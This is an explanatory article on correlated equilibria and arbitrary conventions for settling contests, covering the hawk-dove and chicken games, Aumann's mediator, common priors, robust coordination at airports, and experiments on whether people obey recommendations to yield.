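# Correlated equilibria and arbitrary conventions for settling contests without fighting

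## Contests over one prize and how a convention can settle them

In game theory, a convention for settling a contest is a pattern of giving way that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. The parties want the same prize, only one of them can have it, and losing a fight would do a party more harm than the prize would do it good. Who gives way may depend on something arbitrary, such as a coin toss, the colour of a light or which party arrived first. Drivers at crossroads, ships on crossing courses, animals disputing a territory and computers sharing a radio channel all rely on such conventions, sometimes with nobody to punish a party that ignores them.

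The theory came from several disciplines. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how people who cannot talk to each other can still settle on the same outcome. The philosopher David Lewis built a general account of convention on that work in 1969, and in 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann developed the theory of players who act on a shared signal. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) explained why animals might let an irrelevant difference decide who keeps a territory.

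### The hawk-dove game

Biologists model such contests as the hawk-dove game, one of a family of games that game theorists call chicken. In these games, each side prefers to hold firm if the other yields, and the worst outcome is for both to hold firm. In the hawk-dove game, two parties meet over a prize worth V, and each chooses to play hawk or dove without knowing the other's choice. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove shows that it wants the prize but retreats if attacked. Losing a fight lowers a party's payoff by C.

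Suppose the prize is worth V = 50 and the loser of a fight loses C = 100, in a unit such as money, time or, for animals, expected offspring. Two equally strong hawks each win half their fights, gaining 50 or losing 100, for an average of −25. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 50 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves either share the prize or settle peacefully who gets it, with even chances, so each averages 25.

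| Payoff to one side | The other side fights | The other side gives way |
|---|---|---|
| It fights (hawk) | −25 | 50 |
| It gives way (dove) | 0 | 25 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both sides play hawk, they fight and each gets −25, but either could get 0 by switching to dove. If both play dove, each gets 25, but either could get 50 by switching to hawk. Neither outcome is therefore an equilibrium. The two outcomes in which one side plays hawk and the other plays dove are both equilibria, because the hawk would get 25 instead of 50 by switching, and the dove would get −25 instead of 0. The payoffs don't favour either equilibrium over the other.

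In a third equilibrium, each side randomizes independently. Suppose the opponent fights with probability p. Fighting then brings −25p + 50(1 − p) on average, and giving way brings 25(1 − p). A party would always choose the action with the higher average, so it randomizes only when the two are equal. This happens at p = 1/2, where each action brings 12.5. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that for other values of the prize V and the cost C, the probability of fighting is V/C.

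This mixed equilibrium treats both sides alike, so it is the natural prediction for strangers who cannot tell their positions apart. It is wasteful, because a quarter of all meetings end in a fight, which leaves the pair 50 worse off between them, whereas a peaceful meeting leaves them 50 better off. Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, points out that when the cost of injury is only a little above the value of the prize, fighting destroys almost all of that value. With C at 55, each side fights ten times in eleven and expects just over 2. With C at 500, each fights one time in ten and expects 22.5. The parties therefore have most to gain from replacing independent randomizing with some other way of deciding when C is only slightly above the value of the prize.

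### One coin instead of two

With V = 50 and C = 100, each party in the mixed equilibrium fights with probability one half, as if it tossed a private coin and fought on heads. If both parties instead watch the same coin, the first can fight on heads and the second on tails, with the other giving way each time. No fight takes place, and each side gets 50 half the time and nothing the other half. Its expected payoff is therefore 25, twice what it would be with private coins.

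Two doves would also average 25, but either could get 50 by attacking the other. With the shared coin, neither party gains by deviating. The loser of the toss gets 0 by yielding and −25 by fighting, since its opponent will fight. The winner gets 50 by taking the prize and 25 by holding back. Ignoring the coin is also worse than following it. Against opponents who follow the coin, a party that always fights gets 50 half the time and −25 the other half, an average of 12.5, and a party that always yields also averages 12.5. Gintis runs the same test algebraically for a rule under which whoever reached a territory first fights for it and the later arrival yields. The rule passes whenever C exceeds V.

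The coin here is a signal, which in this literature means anything the parties can observe and use to decide who yields. Aumann called this kind of arrangement, in which no party gains by disobeying as long as the others obey, a correlated equilibrium. A signal works only if the parties read it the same way. If both believe they won the toss, both fight. Maynard Smith and Parker therefore began with animals that know their roles for certain, and found that fights return when that knowledge is unreliable.

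A visible difference between the parties can settle a contest as a coin toss would. Some differences matter in themselves, because one side has more to gain from the prize or is the better fighter. An arbitrary asymmetry, which Maynard Smith and Parker call an uncorrelated asymmetry, affects neither the value of the prize nor anyone's chance in a fight. They conceded that they could give no real example, because almost any actual difference probably has some small effect on one or the other. But they argued that a difference can settle a contest without any such effect. A real difference between two animals can therefore explain why one of them walks away, even if it barely affects the value of the prize or the outcome of a fight.

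If the two roles are called red and blue, "red fights, blue yields" is stable by the arithmetic just given, and so is "blue fights, red yields". Such a rule counts as a convention because another would have worked as well. The mixed equilibrium stops being stable once the parties can see the labels. Suppose everybody in a population fights half the time, and a few members begin to follow the rule "red fights, blue yields". Against the majority they earn 12.5, like everyone else. Against each other they earn 25 on average if each is red as often as blue, while members of the majority still get only 12.5 when they meet a rule-follower. The rule-followers therefore do slightly better than the majority, and the rule can spread.

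Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2021), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, used these values of V and C in a laboratory experiment and gave some of their players red and blue labels. When two doves shared, each was charged 10 and so earned 15 instead of 25. This charge raises the probability of fighting in the mixed equilibrium to 7/12, but players who follow a convention still earn an average of 25 each.

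### Why the cost of losing must exceed the prize

All of this depends on a party doing better by yielding to a determined opponent than by fighting. Yielding gives it 0 and fighting gives it (V − C)/2, so yielding is better only if C is greater than V.

Suppose a lost fight cost 40 instead of 100. Two hawks would then average 5 each. A party told to yield would fight, because it would get 5 by fighting and 0 by yielding. It would also fight if it expected the other side not to, since it would get 50 instead of the 25 from sharing. Both parties would therefore end up with 5 when they could have had 25 by sharing. A coin toss or label could not prevent this, because the party assigned to yield would have no reason to comply. At C = V, that party is indifferent between yielding and fighting, so it has little reason to follow a convention.

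The rule "fight if you hold the item, otherwise yield" is not an equilibrium if both sides still gain something when they fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes it as one in a game where the prize is worth 2 and a fight halves its value. Two hawks then get 1/2 each, so a party without the item gets 1/2 by attacking and 0 by yielding.

The inequality also applies only when both sides are equally likely to win a fight. If one side wins with probability x, its expected payoff from fighting a determined opponent is xV − (1 − x)C. With V = 50 and C = 100, this is positive once x exceeds two thirds. A side that strong would never yield, so a rule requiring it to do so would break down, although a rule in its favour would hold. Maynard Smith and Parker's analysis of unequal fighters contains the same threshold. They call a rule that favours the weaker side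 "paradoxical" and find that it can be stable only where injury is serious and strength does not reliably predict who will win. Arbitrary rules can therefore work only while neither side is confident of winning.

### Contests and pure coordination

The usual textbook example of a convention is the side of the road on which people drive. O'Connor (2026), in *Convention for One*, sets out the game at the centre of Lewis's theory, in which two players choose between A and B, and each gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. Unlike in a contest, nobody minds much which of them prevails. Game theorists call this pure coordination. O'Connor notes that the choices need not be alike. Two dancers, for example, coordinate when one steps forward and the other steps back.

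As in the dance, the parties to a contest must take different actions. But in a contest the rule also decides who gets the prize, so the parties care which rule they use, and red prefers a rule under which red wins.

Some cases fall between these two and involve a milder conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a telephone call that gets cut off. Each party would rather the other paid to call back, but would rather pay than not talk at all. If the custom is that the original caller rings again, the caller may resent paying but still wants the other person to wait, since both will get busy signals if they call at the same time. Lewis made this feature part of his definition of a convention, which requires that everyone prefer that everyone conform, given that nearly everyone does. The economist Robert Sugden pointed out that hawk-dove rules lack this feature. Blue yields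 only because it expects red to fight, and would prefer that red break the rule and hold back, since blue would then get 25 instead of 0.

Sugden concluded that Lewis's definition was too narrow, and treated as a convention any such pattern that is stable once established. His broader usage suits contests better, but it means that not everyone who follows a convention need be glad that the others follow it. Each party to a hawk-dove rule conforms out of self-interest, and the losing party does so to avoid a fight that the other side is ready to start.

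### Focal points

The arithmetic shows that a rule can persist once people expect it, but not how two parties who have never met come to expect the same rule. Schelling's answer was the focal point, an outcome that stands out to both sides and that each can expect the other to notice. According to the American Economic Association, he asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate, and many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station.

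Schelling thought the idea of focal points extended to conflict. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, recount his example of two army commanders who each want as much ground as possible but do not want a battle. Both may see a river or a ridge as the obvious place to stop, even if it leaves one army with the better land. Schelling argued that the commander with the worse land would accept this line anyway, because both commanders expect the line to fall there and neither can point to another that both would recognise.

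Experiments suggest that labels help people coordinate much less when each player prefers a different option. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of players choose between two options labelled X and Y, and paid them only if they chose the same one. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time. In other versions, one player earned more from X and the other earned more from Y. When the preferred option paid $5.10 and the other $5, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that tossing coins would produce. When the preferred option paid $6 or $10, the rate was 46 or 47 per cent respectively, because most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

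The trouble seems to come more from the conflict over who gets the larger share than from the inequality itself. Isoni and colleagues had pairs of players choose between two meeting places, with the same player getting more at either one. These pairs agreed more often than pairs in which each player preferred a different place, even when the payoffs were as unequal as 17 and 4.

Isoni and colleagues suggest that labels attached to the players may work more reliably than labels attached to the choices, such as an X on an option, perhaps because they indicate directly who is to get more. They cite an experiment in which Russell Cooper and colleagues let one player choose first without revealing the choice to the other. The order of moves did not change the payoffs, yet pairs reached the first mover's preferred outcome 62 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when neither player went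 first.

### What to ask of a rule

The same questions apply to any rule that settles a contest this way. What breaks the tie, and can both sides see it? Does the losing party comply because it expects a fight that would do it more harm than the prize is worth, or because somebody would punish it? What would a party gain by disobeying, or by faking the signal to seem the rightful winner? Whom does the rule favour if the same parties keep meeting?

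A party can be worse off under a convention than without one and still do best by following it in each contest. In the running example, a fair coin gives each side an average of 25 per contest. Suppose instead that the same party is blue every time. It then gets 0 in each contest, whereas it would expect 12.5 in the mixed equilibrium, with no rule at all. But it cannot gain by breaking the rule in a single contest, because yielding gives it 0 and fighting a red opponent who expects to win gives it −25. Fighting could benefit blue only if it changed what red expected in later contests.

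## Aumann's shared signal in the game of chicken

In the hawk-dove game, a shared coin toss doubles each side's expected payoff because it removes the fights. Aumann showed that in other versions of chicken the players can do better than with any coin toss if each learns only part of the result of a shared random draw. His 1974 paper had a wider aim, as Forges and Ray (2024) recount in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. He wanted to know what happens when players base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Correlated equilibrium came out of the special case in which they agree.

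### The formal definition

Imagine a mediator, either a person or a machine, that picks one action for each of two players at random, with probabilities that both know. It then tells each player that player's own action and nothing else. Let p(a, b) be the probability that it picks a for one player and b for the other, and let u(a, b) be the first player's payoff. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every recommendation a and every alternative action a′,

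Σ p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every b, and if the same holds for the other player. This inequality is the obedience condition. A player told to play a can work out how likely the other is to have been told each b, and the inequality requires that obeying be at least as good on average, given those chances. With two players and two actions there are four conditions, one for each player and each recommendation.

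*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses this version. In Aumann's 1974 version, the players watch an outside event and may learn more than their own action. Both versions allow the same outcomes, because information matters only if it changes what a player does. The same conditions therefore cover a coin toss, a traffic light or a mediator's private message. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so a player learns nothing about the other's recommendation from their own. The conditions are linear in the probabilities, so the best correlated equilibrium of a small game is easy to compute.

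### Chicken with private recommendations

In Aumann's example, both players get 6 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0.

| Payoff to one side | The other side holds firm | The other side yields |
|---|---|---|
| It holds firm | 0 | 7 |
| It yields | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the players randomize independently and the other side yields with probability q. Yielding then gives an expected payoff of 6q + 2(1 − q), and holding firm gives 7q. These are equal when q is 2/3, so in the mixed equilibrium each side expects 4.67, and both hold firm in one meeting out of nine. A public coin toss that decides who yields prevents both from holding firm, but it gives each side an average of only 4.5 because it also rules out both yielding, which would give them a combined payoff of 12 instead of 9.

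An agreement to yield wouldn't hold, because either player could get 7 instead of 6 by breaking it. Aumann's solution in 1974 was a device with three equally likely results, A, B and C. The first player learns only whether the result is A, and the second only whether it is C. Each holds firm if its own result comes up and yields otherwise, so both yield on B. If the first player learns that the result isn't A, it can't tell B from C, so it doesn't know whether the other will yield. Each player's expected payoff is (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, more than in any Nash equilibrium that treats the two sides alike.

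The players can do even better if both yield more often. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020) gives an example in which the mediator recommends that both players yield with probability 1/2, and picks each of the two outcomes in which only one player yields with probability 1/4. Each player's expected payoff is 6/2 + 7/4 + 2/4 = 5.25. The obedience conditions, which are the same for both players, are as follows:

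| Device | Recommendation | Chance that the other yields | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal results | Yield | 1/2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Three equal results | Hold firm | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Yield | 2/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Hold firm | 1 | 7 | 6 |

With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a player told to yield is indifferent between yielding and holding firm. If the mediator told both players to yield any more often, that player would hold firm, so 5.25 is the most each side can expect when the mediator treats them alike. *On the Value of Correlation* (2012) measures such gains by dividing the best total payoff in a correlated equilibrium by the best total in a Nash equilibrium. Here the ratio is 10.5 to 9.33, a gain of 12.5 per cent. A mediator who could force both sides to yield could raise the total to 12.

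Players may also have reason to obey a device that harms them. Suppose the mediator tells both to hold firm one time in five, and otherwise tells one player, chosen with equal probability, to hold firm and the other to yield. A player told to yield knows the other will hold firm, and gets 2 by obeying instead of 0. A player told to hold firm expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, and again expects 4.67 from either choice. Neither player gains by disobeying, but each expects only 3.6, less than without a device.

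### Why the signal has to be private

If the first player could see that the result was B, it would know that the second was about to yield, so it would refuse to yield and get 7. The arrangement therefore depends on neither player knowing what the other has heard, which is hard to achieve when the two talk in the open. They can imitate a coin toss by each naming 1 or 2 at random at the same time, with one side yielding if the sum is even and the other if it is odd. But if both understand everything that is said, they can reach only Nash equilibria and lotteries over them.

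Blume (2025) found in *Correlation through Language Games* that imperfect understanding can replace the mediator. In his example, a physician and a lawyer play a game of chicken. Each gets 4 if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. They run the lottery just described, but the physician sends medical terms and the lawyer legal ones, and each has a one-in-three chance of not understanding the other. A player who understands follows the lottery, and one who doesn't yields to be safe. As a result, both yield a third of the time, and the player assigned to yield doesn't know whether the other understood. Each player's expected payoff is 3.67, compared with 3.5 if both always understood.

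Private signals can't improve on a public coin in the hawk-dove game with V = 50 and C = 100. Every outcome without a fight is worth a total of V to the pair, whether one side yields or both do, and the coin already avoids every fight. In the experiment by Fabbri and colleagues, sharing has a cost, so a device that sometimes signaled both sides to yield would waste part of the prize. Private signals can improve on a coin only when the pair gets more in total if both yield than if one side takes the prize.

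Forges and Ray note that correlation also cannot raise both players' payoffs above the Nash level in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. It does not help in a standard model of competing producers with linear demand and constant costs either. According to *Extreme Equilibria* (2026), most examples in which correlation does help come from particular economic settings. For contests over one indivisible thing, then, a coin toss already provides the main practical benefit of a signal.

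### Rational players and common priors

Aumann's 1987 paper argues that rational players reach a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator to send them recommendations, provided they share a common prior, which means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. In his model, each possible state of the world is a complete description that includes what every player does. Each player knows some facts about the state, has beliefs about the rest, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given what it knows.

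The short proof treats the state of the world as the mediator's random draw and each player's own choice as the recommendation it received. A player that could gain on average by switching from one of its choices to another would not have been maximizing its payoff. The common prior matters because every obedience condition has to use the same probabilities p. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can come about in this way.

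This doesn't guarantee peace, because the mixed equilibrium of the hawk-dove game, in which a quarter of meetings end in a fight, is also a correlated equilibrium. Aumann's theorem doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium the players will reach, or whether they will find a convention at all.

Much less follows if the players have different priors. Suppose each player in a hawk-dove contest is 99 per cent sure that the other will yield. Both then fight, expecting just over 49 each, and get −25 each on average, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Aumann called an arrangement in which every player finds it best to obey, given its own probabilities, a subjective correlated equilibrium, and acknowledged that the concept rules out very little. In one of his examples, two players each expect to win 3 in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

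Aumann defended common priors by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He counted experience, upbringing and genetic makeup as information. He also contrasted probabilities with tastes, because it makes sense to ask an expert for the odds of an event, but not to ask one what to like. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked again why economists accept personal tastes but not personal probabilities. Hanson (2006) lists Morris among those whom Aumann's argument did not persuade. Hanson himself argues that people who reason by Bayes' rule must have the same priors if they agree enough about where those priors came from.

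Faruk Gul objected to the idea of a prior. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023), first published in 1998, he considers two ways to read Aumann's model. On the first, the states only describe what the players now believe about each other. There was then no earlier stage at which they held a prior, so it is meaningless to say that they shared one. On the second, there was such a stage, but the players must then have had beliefs about their own future actions, and Gul argues that nothing in the Bayesian view requires them to have agreed.

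It is also hard to tell from a single contest whether the parties share a prior. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, studied players' beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on for any finite number of steps. He proved that, in finite models, a common prior restricts these beliefs no more than the weaker assumption that the players agree on which states are possible. Two parties who are each 99 per cent sure that the other will yield could therefore share a prior and have seen misleading evidence. The common prior does imply that such confidence is right 99 times in 100 over all the occasions on which it arises. This is the part of the assumption that matters for a convention, because fights stay rare only if the parties' expectations are usually correct.

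Some defences of correlated equilibrium rely on other assumptions. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, require that the players, taken together, offer no opportunity for arbitrage, which is a set of bets that would bring an outsider a sure profit. They argue that this supports Aumann's conclusion with a weaker assumption than a common prior. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, sets out requirements for a sensible theory of recommendations. It should never recommend an action that is worse than another whatever the other players do, and listing the same action twice under different names should not affect it. If it gives the same advice in each of two games, it should also give that advice to players who don't know which of the two they are in. Only correlated equilibrium satisfies these requirements together with some technical conditions.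 The argument supports it as a standard for advice, but does not establish whether players without an adviser would reach a correlated equilibrium.

### Faulty signals and private strength

Parties may still follow a signal that they sometimes misread. In the hawk-dove game, suppose a coin decides who takes the prize, but each party independently misreads it one time in ten. Both then fight in 9 per cent of meetings and both yield in another 9 per cent, so each party expects 20.5 instead of the 25 it would expect without errors. Each still does best by following the signal as it read it. As the error rate rises towards one half, the signal becomes uninformative and the parties approach the mixed equilibrium, in which each expects 12.5.

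A device can also fail by telling both parties to yield too often. Let r be the chance that, when one party is told to yield, the other is too. A party told to yield gets 25r on average if it obeys and 50r − 25(1 − r) if it fights, so fighting is better once r exceeds 1/2. If the device treats both sides alike and never tells both to fight, r exceeds 1/2 when the device tells both to yield in more than a third of meetings. In Aumann's chicken game, a mediator could tell both players to yield half the time and both would still obey. In the hawk-dove game, parties told to yield by the same device would fight, because attacking a yielding opponent brings 50 instead of 25, a much larger temptation than 7 instead of 6 in chicken.

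*Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) turns this concern into a stricter definition, under which a correlated equilibrium must survive arbitrarily small errors in the mediator's choice of recommendations. In practice, how much a player would lose by disobeying also matters. A party that loses the coin toss in the hawk-dove game would be 25 worse off if it fought, so a small error won't change its decision. In the chicken game with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a player told to yield would lose nothing by disobeying. Aumann's device with three equally likely results lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.25, but a player told to yield would then expect to lose 0.5 by disobeying.

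Parties may also know something about themselves that the mediator doesn't. A party told to yield will fight if it believes its chance of winning exceeds 2/3. Suppose a few parties secretly have a 4/5 chance of beating an ordinary opponent. Such a party gains 20 on average by fighting, so it ignores the instruction to yield. Its opponent, which won the toss, loses 70 on average. If more than about 26 per cent of the losers of the toss are secretly strong, an ordinary winner does better to hold back, so ordinary winners as well as strong losers have reason to break the convention.

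A mediator could ask the parties how strong they are, but they would need a reason to answer truthfully. If the prize went to whoever claimed to be stronger, parties of ordinary strength would make the claim too. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) states the requirement for what game theorists call a communication equilibrium: no player can gain by misreporting its private information, by disobeying the recommendation, or by doing both. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) shows why this requirement limits the mediator in a class of games with quadratic payoffs. The mediator can reward honesty only through the information it gives a player and through the other players' actions, and those players must be willing to follow their own recommendations. In a contest, the threat of a fight deters exaggeration only if the opponent would want to carry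 it out.

### Committing before the signal appears

Now suppose that before the coin is tossed, one party publicly and irrevocably commits to fight whatever the result. The other party can get 0 by yielding or −25 by fighting, so it yields even if it wins the toss. The committed party gets 50 every time, twice its expected payoff from following the coin.

If both commit, they fight and each gets −25. If neither does, they follow the coin and each expects 25. These are the payoffs of the original hawk-dove game, with "commit" in place of "fight" and "wait for the coin" in place of "yield", so the coin has only moved the contest to an earlier stage. If the parties decide independently and simultaneously whether to commit, then in the mixed equilibrium each commits half the time and again expects 12.5, so the whole benefit of the coin is lost. If one can commit before the other, each tries to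 commit first.

Aumann answered a related worry by arguing that any irrevocable commitment open to a player should count as one of its actions in the game. He was considering a player that commits to a mixed strategy, and showed that adding this option does not change the possible outcomes. A public commitment to fight is more disruptive because the opponent sees it before acting. A convention can deal with such a commitment only if the signal comes before anyone can commit, or if the signal also determines who may commit.

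The commitment helps only if the other side sees it. Against an opponent that continues to follow the coin, a party that always fights averages 12.5, half of what it would get by obeying. In 1978, Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial used this comparison to define a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by choosing a fixed action before it sees its recommendation, although it might want to disobey afterwards. Forges and Ray give a three-action game whose only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. A device that the players must accept or reject in advance can give each of them 4, but after one of its three recommendations a player would get 4 by disobeying and only 2 by obeying.

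In a contest with only two actions, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide. A party that always fights behaves differently from an obedient one only when the signal tells it to yield, so secretly committing to fight has the same effect as disobeying that signal. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a common family of methods for programs that learn by playing against each other reaches coarse correlated equilibria, though people often say it reaches correlated ones. These methods guarantee that, in the long run, a program does about as well as it would have with the best single fixed action. Confusing the two equilibria is harmless if the only choices are to fight or yield, but with a third option a program might learn to take part in an arrangement whose individual recommendations it has reason to disobey.

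### Recommendations when costs are uncertain

A mediator that doesn't know the players' payoffs exactly can't be sure that its recommendations satisfy the obedience conditions. Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, add a safety margin to these conditions. Their mediator has an estimate of what each player would lose by disobeying, and treats the error in that estimate as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It chooses a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and gives a recommendation only if obeying would be the better choice with at least that probability. The estimated advantage of obeying must therefore be at least 1.28σ for 90 per cent confidence and 2.33σ for 99 per cent. The conditions remain linear, so the mediator can still compute the best set of recommendations by standard methods.

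Aumann's chicken game shows how much the margin lowers payoffs. Suppose σ is 0.4. With weights of 1/2 on both players yielding and 1/4 on each outcome in which only one yields, a player told to yield has no margin, so any error in the wrong direction, which happens half the time, makes it disobey. For 90 per cent confidence that a player will obey, the mediator can tell both to yield in only about 33 per cent of meetings, and each side's expected payoff falls from 5.25 to 4.99. At 99 per cent confidence, the figures are 22 per cent and 4.83. At 99.9 per cent, no suitable device exists, because the required margin is 1.24 and a player told to hold firm never gains more than 1 by obeying.

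Im and colleagues tested the method in simulations of vertiports, landing sites for small aircraft such as air taxis. Three queues of approaching aircraft competed for two landing sites. Each self-interested queue decided, for each site, whether to occupy it or give way. A queue incurred a penalty of 5 for giving way and, in the main test, a penalty of 10 for every other queue at a site it occupied. A queue with a site to itself incurred no penalty there. The coordinator could recommend site assignments but not enforce them, and it tried to minimize the total penalty. The researchers ran 100 trials with different levels of uncertainty, each with 100 random draws of the queues' actual penalties.

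Im and colleagues compared this coordinator with one that trusted its cost estimates. At intermediate confidence levels, the margin lowered the queues' actual total cost by 30 to 35 per cent, because fewer queues had reason to disobey. Higher confidence levels nearly eliminated disobedience but raised the planned cost, since the coordinator had fewer arrangements to choose from. Beyond some point the actual cost rose again. The coordinator could also relax the margins by learning more about the parties' costs. This helped most where the uncertainty was large, the coordinator often gave the recommendation in question, and the need to secure obedience was limiting the result. Removing the margins from five conditions chosen this way cut the planned cost by up to about 4.5 per cent.

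The published cost formula does not easily account for these results. Under that formula, the cost is lowest when each site is given to one queue. Every queue would then lose at least 5 by deviating, slightly more than the experiment's largest margin of about 4.9. A coordinator could therefore have recommended this outcome at every confidence level without raising the planned cost. The reported trade-off presumably depends on something in the simulation that the formula omits, so the size of the savings is less certain than the reasoning behind the margin.

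Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026) also simulated a busy airport in *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria*. Airlines decide which of their aircraft leave the gate, and a coordinator can only advise them. The paper compares this advice with first come, first served, under which each airline releases its earliest scheduled flight. Over a simulated hour, the advice reduced accumulated delay costs by 7.1 to 8.9 per cent when the coordinator knew the airlines' costs exactly, and by somewhat less when it didn't. The airport reverted to first come, first served if the program found no suitable recommendation in time, which happened more often as uncertainty grew.

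Computing time was also a constraint, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every additional aircraft. Once nine aircraft were waiting, the full calculation took longer than the four minutes available. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) avoids the full calculation by considering only lotteries over outcomes that are already stable without randomizing, much like the public coin in chicken. This gives up any benefit from private signals, and when costs were known, delays were somewhat higher than with the full calculation. But the program handled 14 waiting aircraft in time, equivalent to about 210 aircraft an hour eligible to leave the gate, and airlines rarely had reason to disobey. When the coordinator used the same shortcut without a safety margin, at least one airline deviated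 in 10 to 20 per cent of trials. In the hour-long airport simulation, however, the coordinator without a margin sometimes achieved lower total delay costs when the cost estimates were very unreliable, because it could still recommend efficient arrangements that the safety margin ruled out.

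## Whether people obey a recommendation to yield

Aumann's device works in theory because each player expects the other to obey it. Economists have tested whether people actually obey, usually by having students play chicken over a computer network for small sums. Before each round, a program acts as the mediator, choosing its recommendations with probabilities that the experimenters have announced.

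### Doubts about the other player

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, used a game in which each player got 39 if both yielded and 3 if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48. A quarter of the time, their program recommended that both players yield. Otherwise it recommended that one player, chosen with equal probability, hold firm and the other yield. If both players had always obeyed, each would have earned about 31 on average, compared with 28.5 from a public coin toss. Duffy and Feltovich, who later ran a similar experiment, report in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010) that Cason and Sharma's subjects followed roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations. The subjects earned less than 31, but well above the payoff expected in the mixed equilibrium.

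Subjects obeyed more often when they played against robots, meaning programs that always followed their own recommendations. They may have trusted a robot to obey but not a stranger, or they may have resented yielding 48 to another person but not to a machine. To find out which, Cason and Sharma ran a version in which the robot made the choices and another human subject received its earnings. Subjects still followed the recommendations, so resentment could not be the explanation. The researchers concluded that people disobeyed because they didn't know what their human partners expected, and so didn't know what those partners would do.

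In this game, players who expect even a little disobedience from others have a reason to hold firm when told to yield. If everyone else obeys, a player told to yield faces a partner who holds firm with probability 0.6, and expects 21 from either action. If partners instead disobey one recommendation in five, whichever action it names, the partner holds firm with probability 0.56, and the player expects 22.8 from holding firm but only 22.2 from yielding.

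### Good advice, bad advice and advice that tempts people to cheat

People may have followed Cason and Sharma's recommendations because they formed a correlated equilibrium, because following them would earn more money than the Nash equilibria that treat both players alike, or to please the experimenters. Duffy and Feltovich tried to separate these motives. In their game, each player got 7 if both yielded and nothing if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each player holds firm 40 per cent of the time and earns 5.4 on average.

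The 192 subjects, most of them undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, each played 40 rounds against changing partners, 20 with recommendations and 20 without. Each saw recommendations from only one of four devices. Subjects learned from the instructions what the device's probabilities were and that the advice was optional, and a quiz checked that they had understood this.

| Device | Tells both to yield | Tells one to yield | Tells neither to yield | Average payoff if all obey | "Hold firm" obeyed | "Yield" obeyed |
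|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.00 | 57% | 78% |
| Good | 33% | 67% | 0% | 6.33 | 74% | 73% |
| Bad | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.80 | 48% | 63% |
| Very good | 80% | 20% | 0% | 6.80 | 51% | 61% |

A student who ignored the advice and played the mixed equilibrium would have matched 40 per cent of recommendations to hold firm and 60 per cent of recommendations to yield. Students obeyed clearly more often than this only with the coin toss and the good device.

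The "very good" device is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player it tells to yield does better by holding firm. That player can expect the other to yield eight times in nine, so holding firm earns 8 on average and obeying earns 6.56. Given this device's recommendations, the students played much as they did without any advice, so they weren't just trying to please the experimenters or maximize their joint payoff.

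The bad device does satisfy the obedience conditions, but the students largely ignored it too. A player it told to yield would have lost 3 by disobeying against an obedient partner, as with the coin toss. Yet students obeyed this instruction 63 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the coin toss. They may have rightly doubted that their partners would follow advice that left both worse off. At the observed rates of obedience, the partner of a student told to hold firm did so about 40 per cent of the time, a rate at which holding firm and yielding pay almost the same. Duffy and Feltovich concluded that people follow recommendations only when these form a correlated equilibrium and pay more than the available Nash equilibria.

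Even the advice that students followed barely changed their earnings. They averaged 5.44 with the good device and 5.65 with the coin toss, compared with 5.39 without advice, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Both players have to obey for the plan to work, and under the good device both did so in only 53 per cent of meetings. The evidence on obedience is also limited. The experiment had 192 subjects, but students in a session affected one another, so the researchers treated each session as a single observation, which left four per device. Their main test therefore could not produce a p-value below 0.0625, and they accepted that value as significant.

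### Public coins and private messages

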